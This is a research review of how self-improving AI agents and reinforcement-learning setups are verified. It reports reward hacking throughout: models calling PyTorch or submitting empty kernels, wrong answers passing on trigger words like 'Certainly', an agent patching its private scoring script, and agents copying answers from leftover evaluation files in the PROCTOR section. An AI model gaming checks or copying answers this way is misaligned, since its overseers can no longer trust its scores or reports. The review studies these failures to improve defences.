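VERSE, the full system, gives the optimizer more ways to test a diagnosis. One tool runs a draft on up to three training tasks and counts a task as fixed only if the draft passes it twice. Other tools replay a recorded failure or change one of its steps to see whether the failure depends on that step. VERSE also shortens failure records to the few steps that reproduce the error and tracks which repairs last.

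Wang and colleagues added VERSE to four optimizers. The table shows the accuracy of each selected harness on the 108 Python tasks and then on 107 newer tasks, most of them in other programming languages. The initial harness scored 34.0% on the Python tasks and 27.4% on the newer ones. The averages are simple means of the four rows.

| Optimizer | Alone | With VERSE, no self-editing | With VERSE and self-editing |
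|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% / 28.7% | 34.6% / 28.4% | 42.3% / 37.7% |
| AHE | 34.0% / 26.2% | 38.0% / 35.5% | 35.2% / 30.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% / 29.3% | 40.1% / 31.8% | 34.9% / 30.2% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% / 27.4% | 38.9% / 27.1% | 35.8% / 37.7% |
| Average | 33.9% / 27.9% | 37.9% / 30.7% | 37.0% / 34.0% |

With self-editing, VERSE beat the original optimizer in all eight comparisons. Each result again comes from one run, so this consistency is better evidence than any single result. The benefit of self-editing itself is less clear. VERSE did slightly better on average without it on the Python tasks, but self-editing added about 3 points on the newer tasks.

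The Meta-Harness runs show one way self-editing can help. Without it, the optimizer tested drafts only on tasks that the current harness failed, so none of its 12 tests could reveal that an edit had broken a working task. The self-editing optimizer started the same way, and its first edit fixed three validation tasks but broke two. It then added a rule to test every draft on two failing tasks and one passing task. Its next edit repaired both broken tasks, fixed four others and broke one.

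Across all the runs with this testing tool, self-editing optimizers became better at checking their edits but not clearly better at writing them. They included a working task in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for the other optimizers. When a draft fixed none of its targets, the self-editing optimizers revised it before submission in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for the others. But their drafts fixed a failing target about as often, in 9 of 81 tests compared with 8 of 89.

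In 18 runs, submitted edits broke almost as many validation tasks (134) as they fixed (148), counting only changes that recurred on a second run. Half of all changes in validation results did not recur, so an optimizer that learned from single results would often have learned from noise.

Testing drafts doesn't explain all of VERSE's gains. With AHE and no self-editing, turning off the testing tools lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while removing the failure reports lowered it by 2.2. The optimizer's first nine tests all showed that its drafts didn't work, and it soon stopped testing. In a similar ablation with smaller models, accuracy was 26.9% with tests on a fixed schedule, 32.7% when the optimizer chose the tests, and 29.3% with AHE alone. These are single runs too, but they suggest that a test helps most when it addresses a question the optimizer needs to answer.

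Self-written checks can also be faulty. In one run, the optimizer's tool for sorting failures crashed on every call for a whole round, and its tool for comparing harnesses misread the records until the optimizer corrected it.

### Selecting agents by a hidden grade

VERSE's optimizer receives validation feedback after every round. A stricter separation lets an agent work towards one score while the system uses another to decide what happens to the agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built this separation into AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code.

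AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model or finding a better scheduling algorithm. It sees a public score for each attempt and returns one solution after using up a fixed budget. The system scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

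Suppose the current agent's solutions have an average public score of 0.80 and an average private score of 0.70, and a rewritten agent's solutions average 0.85 and 0.68. A loop that selected on public scores would accept the rewrite, but AIDE² would reject it.

In the eight-day main run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

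The grade is hidden from the inner agent, but the outer agent sees it for every version. The 99 proposals also give many chances for a lucky result, so the increase in the grade may overstate the real improvement.

Tests that the loop never used provide better evidence. On ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, the average score rose from 1,536 for the first agent to 1,790 for the last, compared with 1,511 for the engineers' agent. On 22 machine learning competitions, the average percentile rose from 67.8 to 72.2, compared with 70.8 for the engineers' agent. The last agent also beat the first on a set of research codebases and on a weather forecasting task. Gains on four separate benchmarks are hard to attribute to luck in choosing the highest grade.

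One accepted change affected the grading. A task's private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this, which Srikanth and colleagues regard as a useful repair. The patch may well make the score more accurate, but it can also raise the agent's grade without improving any solution. The agent's code could therefore influence the private evaluation, so hiding the scores did not fully separate the agent from its verifier.

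Another addition was a rule meant to keep the agent from choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores. It lowered each score according to its distance from the middle of the group, but this never changed the order of the candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had not changed any of the agent's choices.

### The fall in reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. Like the earlier workshop study, they compared a kernel's speed on its own with its speed inside a neural network, using 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. A case counted as hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or crashed there.

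The rate fell from 55% (21 cases) for the first agent to 39% for the one accepted at step 47 and 32% (12 cases) for the last. The engineers' agent scored 39%.

This measure has the same weaknesses as the one in the workshop study. It can count a correct kernel for a minor operation as hacking, and an agent can lower the hacking rate by producing fewer fast kernels. The drop in that rate is therefore consistent with more honest optimisation but doesn't establish it.

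Even if the agents did become less prone to hacking, the experiment can't show that the hidden grade was the cause, because the final agent differed from the first in many ways. It explored several approaches in parallel and used much shorter prompts. Every request for code also included a notice that a private test would score the solution and an instruction to prefer methods that generalise. That wording alone might reduce hacking, and an engineer could add it without using a hidden grade to select agents. Srikanth and colleagues say their rates don't show which rewrites produced the fall in hacking.

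The hidden grade changed which rewrites survived. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on public scores. But nobody continued the process from those rewrites, so it is unknown whether their descendants would have hacked more, less or equally often.

A direct test would start several runs from the same agent with the same budget, select rewrites on public scores in half the runs and on private scores in the other half, and then measure hacking on the same kernels. Each method would need several runs because the reported fall in hacking comes from the agents of a single run. This would be expensive. Srikanth and colleagues ran each of two outer agents three times, got average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, and considered three runs too few to tell which agent was better.

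### When the evaluator changes too

Private scores require trusted answers, which many tasks don't have. An agent can instead improve its own evaluator as it works, but then a rising score is ambiguous. If the pass rate goes from 60% to 80% after the evaluator changes, the work may have improved or the new evaluator may be more lenient.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving both an agent's harness and the check on its work without trusted answers. One agent, the actor, does the task, and another, the evaluator, inspects the result with tools. An editor uses the evaluator's findings to propose changes to both agents' harnesses, so a missed requirement can become an instruction for the actor and a new check for the evaluator. For a budget spreadsheet, for example, the first evaluator checked only labels and headings, but a later version read the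 individual amounts and recalculated the totals.

Several rules keep the actor and the evaluator from approving each other's changes by default. The task's requirements and the acceptance rules stay fixed. Before the system replaces the evaluator, the old and new versions inspect the same results, so changes in the actor's work don't affect the comparison. A reviewer with fixed instructions then compares the two reports twice, in opposite orders, and the new evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.

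The system adopts a new actor's harness only if the retained evaluator picks that actor's output as the best available and two separate comparisons, each run in both orders, clearly support the harness. If the evaluator picks an older result instead, the system submits that result without adopting the new actor.

Lin and colleagues gave each task three rounds with two attempts per round. They tested 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 banking tasks and 133 professional assignments from GDPval. The first two columns give the percentage of tasks solved, and the third gives a quality score.

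| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Verify by Doing without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

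Changing the evaluator added 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as the method's results varied between repeated runs. Scores rose on all three sets of tasks, which makes a real benefit more likely. A search that used the benchmark's own scores still did better on all three.

The clearest test of the evaluator compared its initial and final versions on the same six actor outputs for each AutomationBench task. The final version chose a correct output 4.6 percentage points more often, so the evaluator had become better at recognising successful work, not just more lenient.

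As Lin and colleagues describe it, the Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes agents and evaluators together, but it uses held-out ground truth to guide the replacement of evaluators. The evaluator can change only between stages of the search. After a change, the system renews the statistics that depended on the old evaluator, so it doesn't compare agents' scores from different evaluators. Lin and colleagues also describe Double Ratchet, which uses a fixed reference set to choose among metrics as they change.

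Lin and colleagues tested a version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its trusted answers, so that every method they ranked worked under the same conditions. This version scored 33.7% on AutomationBench, 41.2% on the banking tasks and 80.1% on GDPval. These results don't show how well the original system performs, or that an evaluator can do without trusted answers.

In the same comparison, the stricter gate may also have lost useful changes. On AutomationBench, Verify by Doing rejected 89.3% of the actor updates that made the work worse, while the adapted Red Queen system rejected 71.2%. In both systems, about 77% of the accepted updates were improvements. For every 100 harmful updates proposed, Verify by Doing therefore accepted about 11, along with 37 improvements, while the Red Queen version accepted about 29, along with 96 improvements. Either Verify by Doing's editor proposed fewer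 improvements or its gate rejected more of them. The two systems judged different proposals, so these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

None of the rules in Verify by Doing removes an error that every role shares, such as misreading the task in the same way. The main experiments used the same language model for the actor, the evaluator and the reviewer, which makes shared errors more likely. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a wrong result.

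Both harnesses also return to their initial state after each task, so a mistake in the evaluator can misdirect at most three rounds of work. The experiments don't show whether the same rules would prevent the actor and evaluator from drifting together if they kept their changes for hundreds of tasks.

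## Changing the reward when model weights are trained

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdicts to change the model's weights instead of its harness. A false accept can do more damage here than in a gate, because training makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that produced it.

### Learning from a group of answers

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the verifier gives each answer a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

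advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven are honest attempts that fail, and one is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt has −0.38. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely and the honest attempts less likely, including any that was one typing error away from working. If the verifier had caught the wrong answer, all eight rewards would have been zero and the group would have changed nothing.

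The effect is weaker when the model often succeeds. If four of the seven honest attempts had been correct and passed, the false accept and the four correct answers would each have an advantage of only +0.77. False accepts therefore do the most harm on problems the model rarely solves.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average reward is 1 − φ for correct answers and α for wrong ones, where φ is the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers and α is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The model learns from the difference, J = 1 − α − φ, which VerifierBench also uses to score the verifiers that agents write. With α = 0.2 and φ = 0.1, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction.

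### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied only the reward used in training. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before this training.

| Which answers earn the reward | Change on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those that match the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those that match the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
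| Those that match a wrong answer the model often gives | +24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | +21.4 |
| Any answer with something in the final-answer box | +13.8 |

The last reward checks only format, yet it produced almost half of the gain from rewarding correct answers. It worked because of what the model could already do. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in ordinary language. After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of its answers contained code.

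Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding answers only if they also contained no Python. The gain from the format reward then disappeared. They also made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered accuracy by 22 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no useful habit of this kind.

Another model, OLMo2-7B-SFT, wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right less often when it did. The format reward alone made this model worse, but the same reward combined with the ban on Python improved it by 8.9 points. A format reward can shift a model towards an approach it already uses, but it doesn't teach mathematics in either case. The result depends on how well that approach works for the model.

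The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because rewarding a random half of the answers gives no information about which are right. In a later revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how far one batch of answers can change the model. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising a word's probability once it goes from 1% to 1.2%, but a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already favours. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

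Other researchers dispute how much this explains. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen had probably already been trained on many of these problems, so further training may have helped it recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also studies memorisation as the mechanism. But Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even when a model hasn't been trained on the test problems, and that making a model more confident isn't enough to improve it.

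Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards almost never improved models outside the Qwen family. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) improved a version of OLMo-2 by training it with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random text. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem appeared above the random text, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the rewards nor the questions held useful information, so the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had.

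Part of the measured gain may also come from a low starting score. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

The differences between rewards were easier to see on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewarding correct answers clearly worked best, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. An engineer can therefore test whether an agent is learning anything from a verifier by training a second copy with random rewards and comparing the two on new problems.

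### How much error training tolerates

Random rewards are an extreme case, with J = 0. Gupta and Joshi collect experiments with smaller, controlled errors:

| Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Reversed verdicts on 50% of questions (same model) | No learning |
| Reversed verdicts on 30% of questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Accuracy collapses |
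| Reversed verdicts on 10% of individual answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| Wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own mistakes, on 10% to 100% of questions | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower |
| Loose tests for short programs | Training reward 8.4 points higher, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
| A pass for wrong answers that contain "python" | 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% without errors |
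| A pass for wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |

The first two rows fit the theory. Reversing 40% of verdicts gives α = φ = 0.4 and J = 0.2, so correct answers still get more reward on average. At 50% the difference is zero, and above 50% wrong answers get more reward, so training should reverse. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since J was still 0.4 when it collapsed.

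J also gives α and φ equal weight, although they aren't equally harmful. In one set of programming experiments with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. Some researchers therefore advise engineers to minimise false accepts, but others advise them to maximise J.

Findings also conflict on whether random errors only slow learning or permanently lower the model's accuracy. The theory predicts full recovery with enough training, but experiments with a fixed number of steps and a penalty for moving far from the original model found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the conflict to these training settings. With the penalty, the model can settle at a lower accuracy, so more steps may not help.

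Shao and colleagues also found that wrong reference answers led to lower accuracy than correct ones. Their model gained 24.1 points from wrong answers, which seems to contradict the result above, but the baselines differ. They measured the gain from before training, and correct answers gave 5 points more.

The last two rows of the table show why an error rate alone predicts so little. A model can learn to write "python", but it can't learn to cause a random error. It will learn to write the word only if it already does so sometimes and this earns more reward than an honest attempt. A trick that always works earns 1 point, while one that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns once the model solves 70% of the problems.

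*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments that varied how often the "python" trick worked. At 100% the model's accuracy collapsed, at 80% learning was much slower, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the trick and learned almost normally.

Errors can also interact. The researchers combined the "Certainly" fault with a rule that rejected correct answers in one language. Qwen avoided the rejections by answering in Chinese. As a result, it rarely wrote "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same combination.

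Occasional use of an oracle helps, but only to a limited extent. Gupta and Joshi report that a stalled run progressed slowly when a trusted verifier replaced the faulty one every ten steps. The trusted verifier had to grade every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept using the trigger word. If the oracle accounts for nearly all the cost, using it every second step saves only about half.

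Most of these results come from narrow settings. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most tasks are mathematical. No study had yet trained agents on long tasks while measuring the verifier's errors.

### Rules and models as verifiers

Training on mathematics often uses a rule that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Such rules rarely pass a wrong answer but often reject a correct one in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". On MATH-500, one rule had α = 0 and φ = 0.104 (J = 0.90), while an LLM verifier had α = 0.336 and φ = 0.162 (J = 0.50). Rules do worse outside mathematics, and accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

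An LLM verifier can assess answers in unusual forms, but a model trained against it may learn to produce text that the verifier wrongly accepts. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another, accuracy collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

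Some reward rules have the same weakness. One rule for logic puzzles checked only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the general rule that explained them. From about step 250, their rewards rose without a matching improvement in real performance.

Using a model only when the rule rejects an answer keeps most of the rule's protection. TinyV, which does this, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. It corrects false rejections, but it can also pass some of the wrong answers that the rule had caught, and the TinyV paper doesn't report how often this happens. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how much a verifier helps in training. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule, but training with it added only 0.8 points.

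### Kernels that compute nothing

In training on GPU kernels, a false accept can dominate a group, and checks that need little compute can prevent this. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a language model to write kernels for 180 KernelBench tasks. The reward was 0 for a wrong kernel and 0.3 plus speed relative to PyTorch for a correct one, so a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch earned 1.3.

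In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters rarely wrote a working kernel. It found three ways to earn the reward without one:

- It called the PyTorch operation it was supposed to replace.
- It put a broken kernel inside an error handler that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed.
- It defined its solution as a copy of the reference program and added nothing.

The first trick received a reward of 1.3, while an honest kernel that was correct but half as fast as PyTorch received 0.8. When no honest kernel worked, the empty solution was probably the only one in its group to receive a reward. Baronio and colleagues say this is why training reinforced it so strongly.

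They responded by running simple searches of the code and giving no reward to any solution that contained PyTorch's neural network functions, an error handler, or the Python keyword for an empty block. They also switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote working kernels more often. On tasks with several operations, this model still took a partial shortcut by writing kernels for the simple operations and leaving the slow convolution to PyTorch. The researchers then made the search for PyTorch functions stricter to prevent this.

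Comparing outputs with the reference could never catch these solutions, however small the tolerance, because PyTorch produced the right values. The oracle checks the program's output, but the task also requires a new kernel to compute that output. A check of the code's structure can test for this and takes little compute. It can also wrongly flag a legitimate program, since one may also contain an error handler.

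The comparison itself could also pass a kernel that computed only part of the output. KernelBench ran the reference first, and the new kernel could then receive the same block of memory with the right answers still in it. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

When the model received partial rewards for code that compiled or ran, it produced kernels that compiled but weren't correct. Functional checks worked when a solution was required to pass them, but not when passing them earned a reward.

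With the final reward, the model found at least one correct kernel for 82% of 100 test tasks, up from 56%. The average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. Both the reward and the test compared outputs on random inputs, so a numerical error small enough to pass in training could also pass in the test.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with a much stronger model in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*. They trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programs, and identified six kinds of empty solution. Their first defence was a reachability check, which starts at the program's entry point, follows the names it uses and requires that they lead to at least one custom kernel. The last column shows how this check should treat each kind.

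| Kind of solution | What the code does | Reachability check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation and has no kernel of its own | Refuses |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Refuses |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | Passes |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Passes |
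| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Passes |
| Ghost optimisation | Calls the kernel only under a condition that never holds | Passes |

The ghost optimisation passes because the kernel's name appears in the code, even though the line containing it never runs. To catch such cases, Tehrani and colleagues added GPT-5 as a judge, gave it a list of known tricks and let it report new ones. The judge examined only solutions that had passed the reachability check.

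After training, the model wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt for 77.0% of 264 problems, up from 43.7%. It beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8% of them, up from 14.8%. The smaller gain in speed is consistent with the reward, which gave a correct kernel about 0.31 out of 1 even if it was extremely slow, 0.55 if it matched the compiler, and 0.77 if it was twice as fast.

Tehrani and colleagues didn't train a version without these defences or measure the judge's error rates, so the results don't show how much each defence contributed. The judge and the model in training also started from the same GPT-5, so they may share some blind spots.

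### Whether the habit spreads

A model can learn to cheat from examples as well as from its own rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first imitated solutions from another model. Only 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating. The six models then trained by reinforcement learning in a setting where they could overwrite the tests. Two began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the imitation stage, two learned to cheat, and their real performance stalled rather than collapsed.

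These counts suggest that a few bad examples can make the consequences of cheating worse, but they are too small to show that imitation makes cheating more common. Both of the imitating models that cheated were Qwen models; Llama-3.1-8B did not cheat. Using a trusted check to remove the cheating examples before the imitation stage prevented models from learning to cheat. An agent that trains on its own accepted work runs the same risk.

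A faulty reward can also damage abilities it never tests. In one study, a mathematics verifier made errors that depended partly on the format of the answer. After training with this verifier, Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.9% instead of 73.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

A separate judge doesn't always work as a hidden test, because tricks learned against one verifier sometimes work on another. When researchers trained models against judges that reason before they answer, the models learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure real quality.

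These experiments show that a habit can pass from training data to later training and from one judge to another, and that a bad reward can weaken other skills. None of them tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests becomes less honest in unrelated work.

### Training the verifier

Gupta and Joshi report that a fixed verifier can miss many more errors as the model it checks improves. One verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so its α rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

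One response is to train the verifier on text that fools it. Researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. In later training runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge occurred. But a new search found other text that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

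*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* describes a way to train a verifier to find ordinary mistakes. A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution unless it is also given a correct one. The method therefore uses two copies of the model. The teacher criticises an attempt using the reference solution, and the student learns to give the same criticism from the attempt alone. After training, the student works without a reference solution, so the oracle is needed only for the training problems.

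The researchers tested this on mathematics problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. After 20 rounds of criticism and revision, it solved 27.4% of them with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the figures were 21.0% and 2.1%. Training the verifier only to give the right verdict helped much less, because a verdict doesn't show what to repair. When the researchers supplied perfect verdicts, the trained verifier's comments still added 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's.

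They then trained the answering model with this verifier in the loop, starting from a point where ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Its first answers, given before any criticism, also improved from 36.7% to 47.7% correct on the same kind of problem. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

Much of that improvement didn't depend on the trained verifier. Across the hard and hardest mathematics problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model criticised its own work without special training. The gap was larger over 20 rounds of revision, with scores of 43.3% for the trained verifier and 39.4% for self-criticism. Because the reward still depended on the reference answer, a mistaken criticism could waste an attempt but couldn't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

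## Reports from running systems: failures and costs

Most of the experiments so far tested verifiers on faults that a researcher planted or went looking for. Engineers who run self-improving agents for real work encounter faults that nobody planned to study, and they see what each check costs. One documented case shows that a failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens, because engineers can report only the failures they noticed.

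### A broken prompt with a better score

Wahi spent several months of 2026 running loops that rewrite prompts and measured the results with ten evaluation suites. Nine suites consist of contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth of software directories that a model rates for quality. The most instructive failure came from an early prototype of the loop that used the tenth suite.

One language model, the judge, rated each directory from 1 to 5. A second model, the optimizer, rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept the version with the lowest mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. The original instructions had an error of 0.96 points.

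The optimizer then replaced the entire scoring rubric with a short placeholder. Without the rubric, the judge wrote unstructured prose without the rating fields the scoring program expected. For each missing field, the program caught the parsing error and silently filled in a rating of 3. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt as the winner.

A constant answer can have a lower mean absolute error than a judge that ranks every item correctly. Suppose experts rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge puts them in the right order but rates each one a point too high, so its mean absolute error is 1. A program that answers 3 every time has errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, although its answers don't distinguish the best directory from the worst.

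Making the same comparison in advance would have shown that a small gain could come from a judge that had stopped reading the code. If a flat 3 scores 0.92, the original judge, at 0.96, was already slightly worse than giving every directory a 3. Counting the judge's distinct ratings would also have revealed the problem, as it would have for the diversity gate in Wang and Qi's tests, which returned the same score every time.

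The error began as a format error, which a functional check can detect with almost no computation. The scoring program detected it but converted it into a plausible number and passed that number on. If the program had counted each missing rating as a failure, the broken prompt would have ranked last.

A second incident ended in a false reject. An edit changed the requested output from a single record to a list of findings. The agent complied, and its findings were correct, but the scoring script expected a record and crashed. Depending on the suite's error handling, the run either stopped or scored 0%, and the system discarded a sound edit. The same kind of mismatch between a prompt and a scoring script can therefore cause a false accept or a false reject, depending on error-handling code that nobody regards as part of the verifier.

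Some false rejects came from a rule that worked as written. To check whether an agent had quoted the right part of a contract, the system divided the number of words its quotation shared with the reference quotation by the number of words that appeared in at least one of them, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the score is 18/40, or 0.45, and the agent fails. Human reviewers often shorten long provisions in the same way.

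### Wrong labels and a readable answer key

Wahi built a system called PROCTOR in response to such failures. One model diagnoses failed cases, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of these models can apply an edit. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and makes the changes.

As in the loops described earlier, an edit p to the prompt S stays only if

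M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

where M is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher can't override a mechanical rejection.

This rule depends on the labels that determine R, and one of the label errors did serious damage. A program that imported decisions from human contract reviewers searched each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one agreement "compliant" although the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked its answer as a false alarm. To fix this supposed mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

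PROCTOR's acceptance rule wouldn't reliably prevent a repeat. Its mechanical checks don't test whether a tax rule is correct, and the Teacher grades each edit against the failures it is supposed to fix, which here include one caused by the wrong label. The re-run compares the agent's output with the same label, so deleting the rules can raise the pass rate. The deletion would be rejected only if enough correctly labelled cases tested the same rules. For example, if the deletion makes one mislabelled case pass and two correctly labelled cases fail, the pass rate falls by one case and the system restores the old prompt. If the mislabelled case is the only tax case, the pass rate rises and the deletion stays.

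Other early runs failed because the agents could read the answers. The agents had file tools, and their working directories still contained results from earlier evaluations, so they looked up the expected answer for the current case and copied it. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. When Wahi removed the files and the file tools, the same agent prompt scored 68.1% (32 cases). Across six suites, the runs with access to answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

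A mistake in one of the 47 cases revealed the copying. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent could score at most 46. Wahi now plants one such impossible case in a suite and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. The case takes little work to write and can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent reached the answers. It doesn't reveal an agent that copies only some answers or deliberately fails the impossible case, so removing the files and tools is still necessary.

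Hidden test cases would not have caught the copied answers if the agent could read those cases too. They also would not have caught the next failure, in which an LLM judge gave credit to explanations that contained certain technical terms. The optimizer added a fixed preamble full of those terms to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's ability to identify defects didn't change. The same judge would have rewarded the preamble on new cases too, so detecting the problem required a different measure of the agent's work.

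### What PROCTOR's gates caught and what they cost

The costs below come from one run on a suite of 100 cases, while the counts cover about 50 rounds of editing across all ten suites.

| Gate | What it does | Order of cost per edit | Logged rejections or reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | Limit the number of changes, search for instructions to use tools, confirm that the prompt still parses | Negligible | 6 |
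| Teacher | One model call that reads the edit and its context | 10,000 tokens | Not reported |
| Re-run | Runs the agent on the evaluation suite | 10 million tokens | 6 |
| Impossible case | Raises an alarm if the agent passes it | One extra case | 1 |

In that run, the models that diagnosed the failures, drafted the edit and graded it used about 15,000 tokens in total. The evaluation used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many, and took up most of the 14-minute cycle. Wahi treats this ratio as a rough guide because only one run had full records.

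A re-run uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as the Teacher's verdict. By the screening rule given earlier, the Teacher therefore saves tokens if it rejects more than about one edit in a thousand. But the counts leave out its rejections, so nobody can calculate how many tokens it saved.

The six reversals after a re-run are the best evidence that the ground-truth check is needed. In each case, the edit passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, but the agent's pass rate then fell, on one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher only reads an edit, and reading doesn't show how an agent will behave with it.

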